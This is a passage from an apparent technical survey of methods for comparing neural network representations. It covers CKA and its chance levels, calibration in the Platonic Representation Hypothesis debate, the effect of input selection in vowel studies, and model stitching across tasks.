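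Liang and colleagues first compared two architectures trained to recognize bird species, an AlexNet with 57.0% accuracy and a ResNet-34 with 73.1%. They chose layers whose feature maps had similar heights and widths, so the method does not overcome every difference between architectures. They define AlexNet's blind spots as the parts of the ResNet-34 feature that AlexNet could not reconstruct, and its unreliable features as the parts of AlexNet's feature that ResNet-34 could not reconstruct.

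The blind spots were tested by adding them to AlexNet's reconstruction and training a new classifier on the result, which raised accuracy by 16.1 points. But the reconstruction plus the blind spots is, by definition, the ResNet-34 feature itself, and 16.1 points is exactly the gap between the two original networks, so the experiment shows only that ResNet-34 had the better feature. In the other check, removing the unreliable features raised accuracy from 60.3% to 65.6%, but the cleaned feature was reconstructed from ResNet-34, which may have contributed information of its own.

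In a fairer test, Liang and colleagues used pairs of networks with the same design and about the same accuracy. They reconstructed one network's features from the other's and retrained the later layers on the reconstruction. Accuracy rose from about 35% to 38.5% for ResNet-18, from about 43% to 45% for VGG-16, and by less than a point over the better network for ResNet-50. These gains are modest, but they support the researchers' view that features shared by two training runs are more reliable than features learned in only one.

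They also measured what share of a feature's variance remained unshared between two networks of the same design:

| Layer | Different starting weights | Different halves of the training images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fourth convolutional layer | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 0.116 | 0.155 |
| VGG-16, layer conv4-3 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| VGG-16, layer conv5-3 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
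| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 0.776 | 0.275 |

Most of what the networks shared was linear. In AlexNet's fourth layer, for instance, the linear part made up about 82% of the variance. The ResNet-34 row is strange because two networks trained on the same images shared far less than two trained on different images. Liang and colleagues attribute the high instability of deep networks to overfitting on a small dataset, but overfitting should be at least as bad when each network gets only half the images. The second column comes from one pair of networks per design, so chance may have affected the results.

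Two further experiments used the unshared part to follow changes in a VGG-16. Heavier pruning enlarged the unshared part and lowered accuracy. In a series of networks, each trained to imitate the one before, later generations had fewer blind spots relative to the newest. The orders of nonlinearity are harder to compare between architectures because Liang and colleagues set $\lambda$, which affects how much of a feature counts as linear, to 8.0 for AlexNet and 0.1 for all other networks.

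### Do similar features go with similar behaviour?

Researchers began to test whether similarity measures track what networks do. In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt compared CCA, CKA and Procrustes on BERT and ResNet networks. They made some changes that affect a network's function, such as deleting principal components of a representation, and others that mostly do not. They then checked which measures responded to the first kind but not the second. Procrustes did well overall. In 2022, Davari and colleagues found that CKA could change a great deal with little change in function.

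Network A shows how this can happen. Suppose its species neuron's output for the first photograph, before centring, is 10 instead of 2. A classifier that answers "dog" whenever this neuron's uncentred output is positive still gives the same four answers. But CKA between the old and new versions of A is only 0.69, and it approaches 0.40 as the output for that photograph grows further. CKA depends on squared variation, so one input with an extreme response can outweigh all the others.

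*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, texts and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether networks with less similar features differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained with different proportions of random labels, different misleading shortcuts in the data, or different amounts of altered training data. The last checks whether similarity falls as the distance between two layers of one network grows.

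No measure was best for every type of data. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which finds each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many neighbours the two networks share. Scaling the features also affected the results. Two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether they first scale the features to the same overall size. On BERT, the version without scaling scored 0.86 out of 1 at separating networks trained on different proportions of random labels, while the version with scaling scored 0.49.

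ReSi is broad, but it provides limited evidence about comparisons between architectures because each test uses one architecture at a time and varies the starting weights, the training data or the layer. A measure could do well on all the tests and still react to some irrelevant difference between a convolutional network and a transformer.

Bo and colleagues did compare architectures. They took 19 vision models, among them convolutional networks, transformers and a few untrained networks, and computed nine representational measures for every pair. They then trained linear classifiers on the features and compared the classifiers' predictions using ten behavioural metrics, such as whether two models make the same mistakes. They repeated this on 20 datasets. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with behavioural similarity:

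| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity is a version of linear regression common in neuroscience. Bo and colleagues suggest that it tracks behaviour poorly because its mapping is so flexible that a trained network can predict an untrained one's activations quite well.

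These correlations favour measures that preserve distances, but they may be partly due to the untrained networks. Untrained networks behave very differently from trained ones, so a measure that only separated the two groups would still correlate with behaviour. The three measures at the top of the table were also the best at separating them. The ranking would be more convincing if it held among trained models alone.

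### Which measures separate architecture families?

In the experiments of Bo and colleagues, behavioural metrics easily separated trained from untrained models but barely separated convolutional networks from transformers. Soft matching separated these two families best. It pairs individual neurons with similar responses, and can split a neuron between several partners when the networks have different widths. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the result, but rotating the representation can. Sensitivity to architecture is useful for studying how two designs reach their decisions, but it is a drawback when testing whether they reach the same ones.

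Wu and colleagues tested how well different similarity measures separate families of vision models, using 35 models trained on the same ImageNet images. They defined a family by both architecture and training method. They scored each measure by $d'$, the difference between the average similarity within families and between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. RSA scored 3.95, CKA 3.91, soft matching 3.59, Procrustes 2.96, linear predictivity 2.09, and the two versions of CCA 1.55 and 1.02. Among the measures that fit a mapping between neurons, separation fell as the mapping became more flexible. One explanation is that a linear predictor can extract much the same information from different families, even though they arrange it differently.

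Wu and colleagues combined the measures by building a network of links between models for each measure and updating these networks repeatedly. Each update strengthened links that other measures also supported and weakened isolated links. The combined similarities had a $d'$ of 11.84, about three times that of the best single measure. Part of this gain probably arises because the procedure pulls neighbouring models together, which reduces the spread in the denominator of $d'$.

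Models trained without labels mostly clustered together, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. A convolutional ResNet trained without labels was closer to transformers trained without labels than to a ResNet trained with labels. ConvNeXt and Swin, which mix ideas from both designs, grouped with transformers trained to fill in missing parts of images. So even among models trained on the same images, architecture alone did not determine how a model arranged images.

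### Comparing whole networks

Bo et al. and Wu et al. mostly compared networks at the layer just before the output, which has a similar role in every model. But two networks can reach the same final arrangement by different routes, which comparing a single layer from each would miss. For example, one might sort images by shape and then by colour, and the other by colour and then by shape.

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared sequences of layers instead. They used information imbalance, a measure based on nearest neighbours. For each image $i$ out of $N$, one finds the nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up its rank $k_i$ among the neighbours in layer B. The score is the average of these ranks, multiplied by $2/N$:

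$$\text{imbalance from A to B} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i.$$

The score is close to 0 if the neighbours match and close to 1 if they are unrelated. Unlike CKA, it can differ between the two directions, so it can show that one layer holds information the other lacks.

Mahaut and Baroni compared the layers of four large models using 10,000 images. Layers at the same relative depth in different models were usually the most alike. The exception was iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel, whose layers were so similar to each other that another model's layer predicted all of them about equally well. In ConvNeXt, similarity jumped up and down from one layer to the next. It changed more smoothly in versions of ConvNeXt trained without labels, so convolution alone can't explain the jumps.

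The two directions differed most for DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. Other models predicted the neighbours in its last layers poorly, with scores above 0.4 and up to 0.92. In the opposite direction, a late DINOv2 layer predicted the layers of ViT, a transformer trained to classify images, with scores of 0.4 or lower. A likely reason is that DINOv2's late layers still group images by colour and texture as well as by meaning, whereas the classifiers' late layers have lost much of the information about colour and texture.

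In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) instead merge several layers of each network into one table before comparing networks. They turn each layer's inner products into a table of probabilities for a random walk between inputs. In network A above, a walk at the long-haired dog stays there with probability 0.5, moves to the other dog with probability 0.4 and to the long-haired cat with probability 0.1, and never moves to the short-haired cat. Multiplying the tables of several layers gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer. The product gives most weight to pairs of inputs that are close together in several layers. CKA then compares the products from two networks.

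On the ReSi tests, this method predicted differences in accuracy between BERT networks with a correlation of 0.43, compared with −0.06 for ordinary CKA on the last layer and 0.35 for the best of the 24 older measures. On ResNet-18, however, the merged version did worse than ordinary CKA, with 0.17 against 0.36. Layers spread across the network worked best for predicting differences in accuracy, but the deepest layers worked best for differences in individual answers. Researchers with a new pair of networks would not know in advance which layers to merge. They also can't merge all of them, because multiplying many such tables together produces a table with nearly identical rows, which removes the differences between inputs.

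## When is a similarity score high?

In the example with four photographs, network A responds to species and coat, network B responds to species and background, and their CKA is 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. To judge whether this is high, we can shuffle B's rows, which pairs each photograph's features in A with those of a random photograph in B. There are 24 ways to pair the rows. Four of them give a CKA of 0.98, four give 0.87, and the other sixteen give 0.65, 0.43, 0.22 or 0.11. The average is 0.54, and a third of all pairings give a CKA at least as high as the correct one. So although both networks respond to species, a CKA of 0.87 on four photographs is no evidence that they do.

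To tell whether a raw similarity score is high, we need to know what unrelated features would score on the same inputs. This chance level can be close to 0 or close to 1.

### The chance level of CKA

Suppose that two layers have widths $p_1$ and $p_2$, and that their outputs for $n$ inputs are all independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of linear CKA, $\|G^TF\|^2$, contains one squared sum for each of the $p_1p_2$ pairs of neurons. Each sum has $n$ random terms that largely cancel, and its square averages $n$. In the denominator, each neuron also meets itself. Nothing cancels there, so each of these squared sums is about $n^2$, and $\|F^TF\|^2$ comes to about $p_1n^2 + p_1^2n$. Together this gives

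$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p_1p_2n}{\sqrt{p_1n(n+p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2n(n+p_2)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_1+n}\cdot\frac{p_2}{p_2+n}}.$$

This is an approximation. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give it in nearly the same form, with $n+1$ in place of $n$. For two layers of equal width, it gives these values:

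| Width of both layers | Inputs | CKA of unrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 512 | 0.89 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 512 | 512 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 10,000 | 0.05 |

Real layers vary much more along some directions than along others, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all shuffles of the inputs:

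$$\frac{\sqrt{r_1r_2}}{n-1}, \qquad r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along a layer's $i$-th main direction. The participation ratio $r$ counts the directions a layer uses, giving little weight to directions along which it barely varies. If two layers of 4,096 neurons each had a participation ratio of 50, their chance level on 512 inputs would be about 0.10 instead of 0.89. Layers of the same width can therefore have different chance levels, so we can't calculate the chance level from the architecture alone.

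Murphy and colleagues showed how this can mislead. They compared two image networks with brain recordings from people who had looked at the same pictures. For recordings of the brain's magnetic field, ordinary CKA rose from the early layers to the late ones, but it rose just as much after they shuffled the pictures. Without that check, the rise could be mistaken for a finding about vision. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) found in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* that CKA rose with dimension in simulated data with no correspondence, while variants that use only nearest neighbours were steadier.

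### Debiasing and shuffling

Much of the chance level comes from comparing each input with itself. The diagonals of $FF^T$ and $GG^T$ contain the squared lengths of the features. These are positive in both networks, so they raise the score whether or not the networks agree. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the remaining terms. Shi and colleagues prove that its average over all shuffles is exactly zero. Its typical deviation from zero is about $1.4/n$, or 0.003 for 512 inputs. In the experiment with brain recordings, debiased CKA was close to zero for the magnetic data and slightly positive for brain scans.

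Debiased CKA is still a biased estimate of the CKA one would get from unlimited data. It divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and such a ratio is generally biased. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, so no formula can remove the bias completely.

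Shuffling provides a chance level for any measure, including those with no debiased version. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the inputs of one network many times, recompute the score each time, and take the value $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\, 0\right),$$

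where $s$ is the raw score and $s_{\max}$ the highest possible one. A raw CKA of 0.95 becomes 0.55 if $\tau$ is 0.89, but stays at 0.95 if $\tau$ is 0.05. In the example with four photographs, $\tau$ is 0.98 and the calibrated score is zero.

Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores is well above a typical one. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't remove this inflation. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all layers, take the highest score, and repeat, so that $\tau$ describes the maximum that unrelated networks would reach.

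### Do large models converge on one representation?

Chance levels became important in a dispute about large models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences similarly reflect the same world, so a network that models either well enough may end up modelling that world.

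Huh and colleagues gave reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. If there is a best representation, a larger network is also more likely to be able to learn it. They also noted that different senses may capture different information, which could prevent full convergence. Touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour.

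They first compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks were also more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own according to the language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. This score is called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the vision models.

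Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 pictures with 204 pairs of models. Better models also tend to be wider and deeper, so their raw scores would rise with capability even if nothing converged. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
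| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The overlap barely changed because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours, which is 0.01 here whatever the width. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched in which pictures were close together but not in how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They say it refines the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it, since networks that had all the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

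Even the agreement on neighbours is fairly coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of 0.135 between one vision model and one language model on 1,024 pictures, an average of 1.35 matching neighbours out of ten. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures, the overlap fell to 0.008. With so many pictures to choose from, a vision model may find cars photographed in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection. They also found that the link between a language model's strength and its overlap with vision models levels off for recent models.

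Shi and colleagues reply that keeping ten neighbours in a larger collection tests agreement at a finer scale, and that this change of scale explains at least part of the fall. But Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models for the same kind of input stayed similar under the same change. Models can therefore agree at this finer scale, although the tested vision models mostly did not agree with the language models.

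Shi and colleagues' objection to the calibrated CKA results is stronger. When a study calibrates the highest score over all layers, $\tau$ tends to be set by the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 and its $\tau$ is 0.15, while a larger model's best score is 0.40 and its $\tau$ is 0.32. The calibrated scores are 0.18 and 0.12, so the larger model now looks less aligned, even if its best-matching layer has a low chance level. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of each model alone. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed depth, halfway up or at the last layer, the trend kept its sign.

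There is good evidence that vision and language models share coarse neighbourhoods, but whether their overall arrangements converge is still open. Even if they do, whether the models represent the same thing would remain a philosophical question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that they do.

### Which inputs, and in what groups?

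Every measure of representational similarity starts from a condition set, which is the inputs included in a comparison and the way they are grouped. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (October 2026), Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much this choice matters. They used vowels, because the right arrangement of vowels is known independently of any network. Phoneticians describe a vowel by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, which track how high and how far back the tongue is. Standard signal processing recovers these formants from a recording, and the distances between vowels in this two-dimensional space serve as the reference.

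The recordings were read speech in fifteen languages, which distinguish between five vowel categories (Spanish) and 28 (English). Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations. For each one, they averaged the features of all recordings of a vowel, computed the distances between vowels, and used RSA to correlate these with the reference distances. To give the scores a unit, they set zero at the score of untrained networks and 100% at exact recovery of the reference:

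| Representations | Median RSA score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| The reference compared with itself | 1.00 | 100% |
| 8 pretrained speech and audio models | 0.90 | 80% |
| 3 sets of spectral features, computed without training | 0.85 | 71% |
| 4 neural audio compressors | 0.84 | 68% |
| Raw formants | 0.76 | 51% |
| 9 untrained networks | 0.50 | 0% |
| An image model that "sees" the sound, in two versions | 0.33 | −35% |

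On this scale, pretraining adds 9.4% over the spectral features. A simple frequency analysis also reaches a raw score of 0.85, so that score is less impressive for a speech model than it seems.

Khaous and Wisniewski then varied the choice of vowels. On English, they compared HuBERT-large, a pretrained speech model, with one of the sets of spectral features, using 500 random selections of vowels at each of several sizes. With five vowels, the model's average lead was 0.0545, but the leads from two random selections differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times as much. If the leads followed a bell curve, the spectral features would score higher in about a third of the selections.

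The number of vowels had no measurable effect on the average lead, which stayed between 0.054 and 0.059 from five vowels to all 28. With more vowels, though, the lead depended less on which ones were selected. The standard deviation between selections fell from 0.144 with five vowels to 0.047 with twelve and 0.023 with twenty. Part of this decrease is automatic, because any two selections of twenty out of 28 share at least twelve vowels. Still, a comparison on a large set is much more reliable than one on five categories.

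Random selections might include sets that no linguist would choose. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only the sets about as spread out as a real language's vowels, the standard deviation with five vowels fell by about a fifth, to 0.113, still twice the size of the effect. Four statistics summarizing how a selection covers the vowel space explained only about 10% of the variation in the lead, so a paper needs to list every category it uses.

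The scores also depended on how the vowels were grouped. Merging the 28 English vowels into twelve broader categories raised every score, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03. A strong pretrained model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Discarding very short vowels can also shrink a lead. Researchers often do this because the formants of such vowels are hard to measure. In Polish, the only language in which the spectral features were ahead, raising the minimum vowel length from 0 to 100 milliseconds cut their lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

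### The advantage of the best layer

Reporting each model's best layer favours deep models, because a pretrained model with 25 layers has 25 chances to match the reference, whereas a set of spectral features has one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated this advantage by comparing models at the same relative depth. It came to 5.2% of their scale, which is 46% of the pretrained models' reported margin over the spectral features, so the pretrained models still led by about half the reported margin.

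In a second test, on computer-generated images of simple shapes, the choice of layer determined whether a trained model scored higher than the raw pixels. The reference is exact because the program that drew the images also recorded each shape's position and size. At its best layer, a trained ResNet-50 scored 0.731, against 0.693 for the raw pixels. At matched depth it scored 0.605, and all three trained models scored below the raw pixels. The choice of layer could also skew the layer-by-layer comparisons in earlier sections whenever one network has more layers to choose from than the other.

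### Which conclusions held up?

Khaous and Wisniewski also checked whether these choices changed rankings, and found that the rankings of models mostly stayed the same. Between two random selections of fourteen vowels, the rankings of all 27 representations had an average correlation of 0.93. With five vowels, the correlation fell to 0.54, and to 0.31 once they excluded the untrained networks and the image model, which are easy to tell apart from the rest. Sets this small occur in practice, since Spanish has five vowel categories in this dataset.

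Rankings of languages were much less stable. Khaous and Wisniewski ranked the languages by how far a pretrained model beat the spectral features in each. The original ranking had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking they got after changing the minimum vowel length, and 0.52 with the one they got after changing the distance formula. A claim that a speech model works better for one language than another could therefore depend on an unreported setting.

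The choice between RSA, CKA and Procrustes made less difference. The advantage of pretraining was 9.4%, 8.7% and 6.7% of their respective scales. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that what researchers compare matters more than how they compare it, but the evidence for this ordering is weaker than their title suggests. On a common scale with fourteen vowels, changing which vowels were selected moved the advantage by 10.7%, changing the minimum length moved it by 8.6%, and merging categories moved it by 8.3%. Only the interval for vowel selection excludes the other two. It is narrow partly because it comes from repeated selections within one language, while the interval for minimum length reflects differences among all fifteen languages.

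Khaous and Wisniewski list other limits. The results on selecting and merging vowels come from English alone, the only language in the sample with 28 categories. They tested only one effect outside speech, that of choosing the best layer. Grouping matters only in studies that pool several inputs into one condition, though every study has to decide which inputs to include. The reference is itself a measurement, and a consistent error in tracking the formants would go unnoticed. They also registered ten predictions in advance, and five were wrong. One of these was that the bias of a length filter, which is easy to compute, would show how much the filter distorts a comparison. Researchers therefore have to repeat the analysis with other settings to measure the distortion.

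### Symmetries in the inputs

A low score can also be misleading. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a layer of four neurons that encodes a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction, less to directions further away, and not at all to directions more than 90 degrees away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can be rotated by any angle.

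Suppose one network has four neurons that prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another has four that prefer 45, 135, 225 and 315. We show both networks the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270. In the first network, each direction activates a single neuron, so no two directions share an active neuron. In the second, each direction activates two neurons equally and shares one of them with the next direction. But in both networks, subtracting the outputs of opposite neurons gives the exact coordinates of the direction, so both encode it equally well.

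On these four inputs, the CKA between the two networks is 0.82. This is also the chance level, because the first network's features are all equally far apart, so shuffling them does not change the score. The calibrated score is therefore zero, even though the two networks encode the same information equally well. More test directions would make the comparison fairer but would not solve the general problem, because no rotation of the features turns one network's code into the other's.

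Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the effect in trained networks too. They trained 1,000 small auto-encoders on rotated copies of one handwritten character. The networks ended up with different starting angles, and the further apart two networks' angles were, the lower their CKA, with a correlation of −0.91. The starting angle had no clear relation to how well a network rebuilt the images.

The effect shrinks as more neurons cover the circle, provided that each still responds to a wide range of directions. But training can undo this by pushing many neurons towards the same few directions. The two codes are also equivalent only for tasks that treat all angles alike, and reading upright text is not one of them. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that rotation can affect CKA in three standard image models, but they leave open how much this matters in practice. To build a measure that ignores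 such differences, researchers would need to know the symmetry, and for natural photographs they often don't.

### How many inputs and neurons are enough?

A score from a limited sample also has a random error. Xiong and colleagues derived a bound for a relative of CKA, the centred kernel distance (CKD). CKA measures the angle between two networks' tables of inner products, whereas CKD measures the distance between them. Its square does have an unbiased estimator, and for $n$ inputs and $p_1$ and $p_2$ sampled neurons, the variance of this estimator is at most

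$$C\left[\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\right], \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2},$$

where $C$ depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can get. The rate at which the error shrinks doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have, so photographs need not require vastly more samples than simple shapes.

The bound also shows that adding inputs has limited benefit unless we also add neurons. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons from each network, $\varepsilon$ is 0.030. Using 10,000 inputs lowers it only to 0.020, while using 200 inputs and 200 neurons from each network lowers it to 0.015. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons similar, and they saw the same pattern in trained image networks and in recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. This advice matters most for brains, where an electrode reaches few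 neurons. In an artificial network we can read every neuron in a layer, so the only error in a claim about that one layer comes from the choice of inputs.

CKD depends on the overall scale of the features, so it would fail the VGG-16 rescaling test. CKA would pass, but it has no comparable error bound yet.

### What a comparison must report

- The inputs, the rule for admitting them, and every category if the study groups them, with results under at least one other reasonable choice.
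- The number of inputs and the chance level, computed from shuffled inputs that go through the same steps as the reported score, including any search for the best layer.
- Which layers the study compares and how the researchers chose them, with a result at matched depth next to any best-layer result.
- The scores of an untrained network and, where a reference exists, of exact recovery.
- The measure and its settings, such as the formula for distances, the number of neighbours, and whether CKA is debiased.
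- A range of error from repeating the calculation on resampled inputs, and on resampled neurons if the study reads only some of them.

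## Do results on one task carry over to another?

A high CKA between two features doesn't show whether a network could use one in place of the other. Stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, tests this directly, but only on the chosen task. Whether the result holds for other tasks depends on how the tasks are related.

### How stitching works

Suppose that networks A and B both sort dogs from cats, and we want to know whether A's second-layer feature can replace B's. We freeze both networks, cut each one after its second layer, and keep A's early part and B's late part. Between them we insert a small trainable mapping $s$, the stitch, so that the new network computes

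$$B_{>2}\big(s(A_{\le 2}(x))\big).$$

The stitch is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the feature by a matrix and adds a constant to each number. We train only the stitch and then test the whole network on new photographs.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) define the stitching penalty as the stitched network's error minus B's own error. If B is wrong on 5% of photographs and the stitched network on 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points, which is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.87. A powerful stitch could learn the task by itself, so they kept the stitch simple and checked it by stitching in an untrained network. The untrained network gave a high penalty, especially when the cut was at a deep layer. For networks that differed only in their starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at every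 layer.

One stitch tests only one direction. If A's feature holds both breed and coat while B's holds only breed, a stitch from A to B can drop the coat, but no stitch from B to A can restore it. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, therefore train a stitch each way and keep the worse result:

$$S = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy of A stitched into B}}{\text{accuracy of B}},\; \frac{\text{accuracy of B stitched into A}}{\text{accuracy of A}}\right).$$

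They also connect stitching to usable information, which is how much a feature reduces the loss of a given family of predictors. If the best stitch from A gives a higher loss than B's original loss, the difference is the usable information about the label that B's feature adds to A's. The predictors here are B's late layers, with or without a stitch in front.

### From dog breeds to animals and vehicles

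Let a set of photographs show terriers, poodles, cars and trucks in equal numbers. The fine task is to name which of the four a photograph shows, and the coarse task is to say "animal" or "vehicle". The fine label $Y$ determines the coarse label $Y'$, so we can write $Y' = g(Y)$. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two features $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ hold the same information about the fine label, they also hold the same information about any coarser one. In one direction,

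$$I(Z_2;Y' \mid Z_1) \;\le\; I(Z_2;Y \mid Z_1) = 0,$$

where $I(Z_2;Y \mid Z_1)$ is the information that $Z_2$ adds about $Y$ for someone who already has $Z_1$. The other direction works the same way. If $Z_2$ adds nothing about which of the four kinds a photograph shows, it can't add anything about whether the photograph shows an animal.

Results on the coarse task need not carry over to the fine task. Suppose that $Z_1$ identifies all four kinds (terrier, poodle, car and truck) and $Z_2$ only separates animals from vehicles. Both carry the full 1 bit about the coarse label, but $Z_1$ carries 2 bits about the fine label and $Z_2$ only 1. On the fine task, a network that receives $Z_2$ through a stitch can only guess between the two animals or the two vehicles, so it is right half the time.

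This result assumes an ideal reader, which makes it nearly trivial for language models. Each layer of a standard transformer retains the whole prompt, so an unlimited stitch could connect any two layers for any task. Almudévar and Ortega therefore restate the result for a limited family of predictors. They require that merging a predictor's fine answers into coarse ones, for example by adding the probabilities of "terrier" and "poodle", always gives another predictor in the family.

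That condition is mild, but it isn't sufficient. The proof assumes that equal average loss on the fine task leads to equal average loss on the coarse one. This can fail, as the following example (not from the paper) shows. Network 1 narrows 60% of the photographs of each kind down to a pair within one group, such as "terrier or poodle". It narrows the other 40% down to a pair across groups, either "terrier or car" or "poodle or truck". Network 2 does the same with the percentages swapped. Both have a loss of 1 bit on the fine task, since a pair always remains, and a stitch that passes the pairs on unchanged works in both directions. But on the coarse task, network 1 has a loss of 0.4 bits and network 2 a loss of 0.6. The result does hold if the stitched network gives the same probabilities as the original for each photograph. To generalize from a fine task, a study should therefore report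 agreement on individual predictions as well as average accuracy or loss.

Reconstructing the input is the most fine-grained task, because any label that depends only on the photograph is a coarser version of it. Suppose two features can each be mapped onto the other without loss, using mappings from the permitted family. They then support the same predictions on every task derived from the input, because the mapped feature matches the original for each photograph.

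"Without loss" is a strict requirement, though. Suppose one neuron outputs $\pm 10$ for species and another $\pm 1$ for coat. A mapping that recovers only species explains 100 of the 101 units of variance, a similarity of 0.99, yet it loses coat. For imperfect matches, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error of a stitched network using kernel alignment, a type of score that includes CKA.

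### Testing the result on 58 networks

Almudévar and Ortega tested these relationships on 58 image classifiers across 14 architectures, using six datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They report 12,459 comparisons between layers. That total includes each pair in both directions and each layer paired with itself, so there are 6,053 pairs of different layers.

Stitching results often differed greatly between the two directions, although the most common difference was near zero. Training a stitch in only one direction can therefore easily make containment look like similarity.

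The researchers measured representational similarity as the share of one feature's variance that a mapping from the other could explain, taking the lower value of the two directions. Affine mappings gave the highest similarity, then rotations with uniform scaling, then rotations alone. This order necessarily held for every pair because each family of mappings contains the next. The choice of family affects interpretation because two features can appear different when only rotations are allowed and nearly identical when any affine mapping is allowed.

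Almudévar and Ortega then compared standard scores with the similarity obtained from rotation and uniform scaling. The $R^2$ was 0.937 for CKA, 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA, a version of CCA that first drops directions with little variation. CKA is therefore a good proxy for similarity under this kind of mapping, at least in simple feed-forward networks, the only kind they compared. They left out convolutional networks because their stitches apply the same mapping at each image position, whereas CKA does not account for position.

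The researchers ran the fine-to-coarse test on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses. They kept the networks trained on the 100 classes, added a new linear output layer for the 20 superclasses, and repeated the stitching. Similarity was almost always at least as high on the coarse task as on the fine one. The exceptions occurred where both scores were near their maximum, and the researchers attribute them to noise in training the stitches. Chance may explain some of the gap between the scores, because a random guess is right 5% of the time with 20 classes but only 1% with 100.

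As predicted, when representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also kept their accuracy, so dissimilar features can still serve the same task.

All 58 networks were supervised vision models, and none were transformers. Almudévar and Ortega compared convolutional networks only with other convolutional networks, and fully connected networks only with other fully connected networks. Every network in the CIFAR-100 test had also learned the fine labels, so the test doesn't show how much fine information a network keeps if it learns only the coarse ones.

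In 2021, Bansal and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10 and stitched its layers into a network trained on all ten classes. The first half of its layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own, but the later layers did not. Training on the coarse task apparently left the early features general enough for the fine one, though the theory does not guarantee this.

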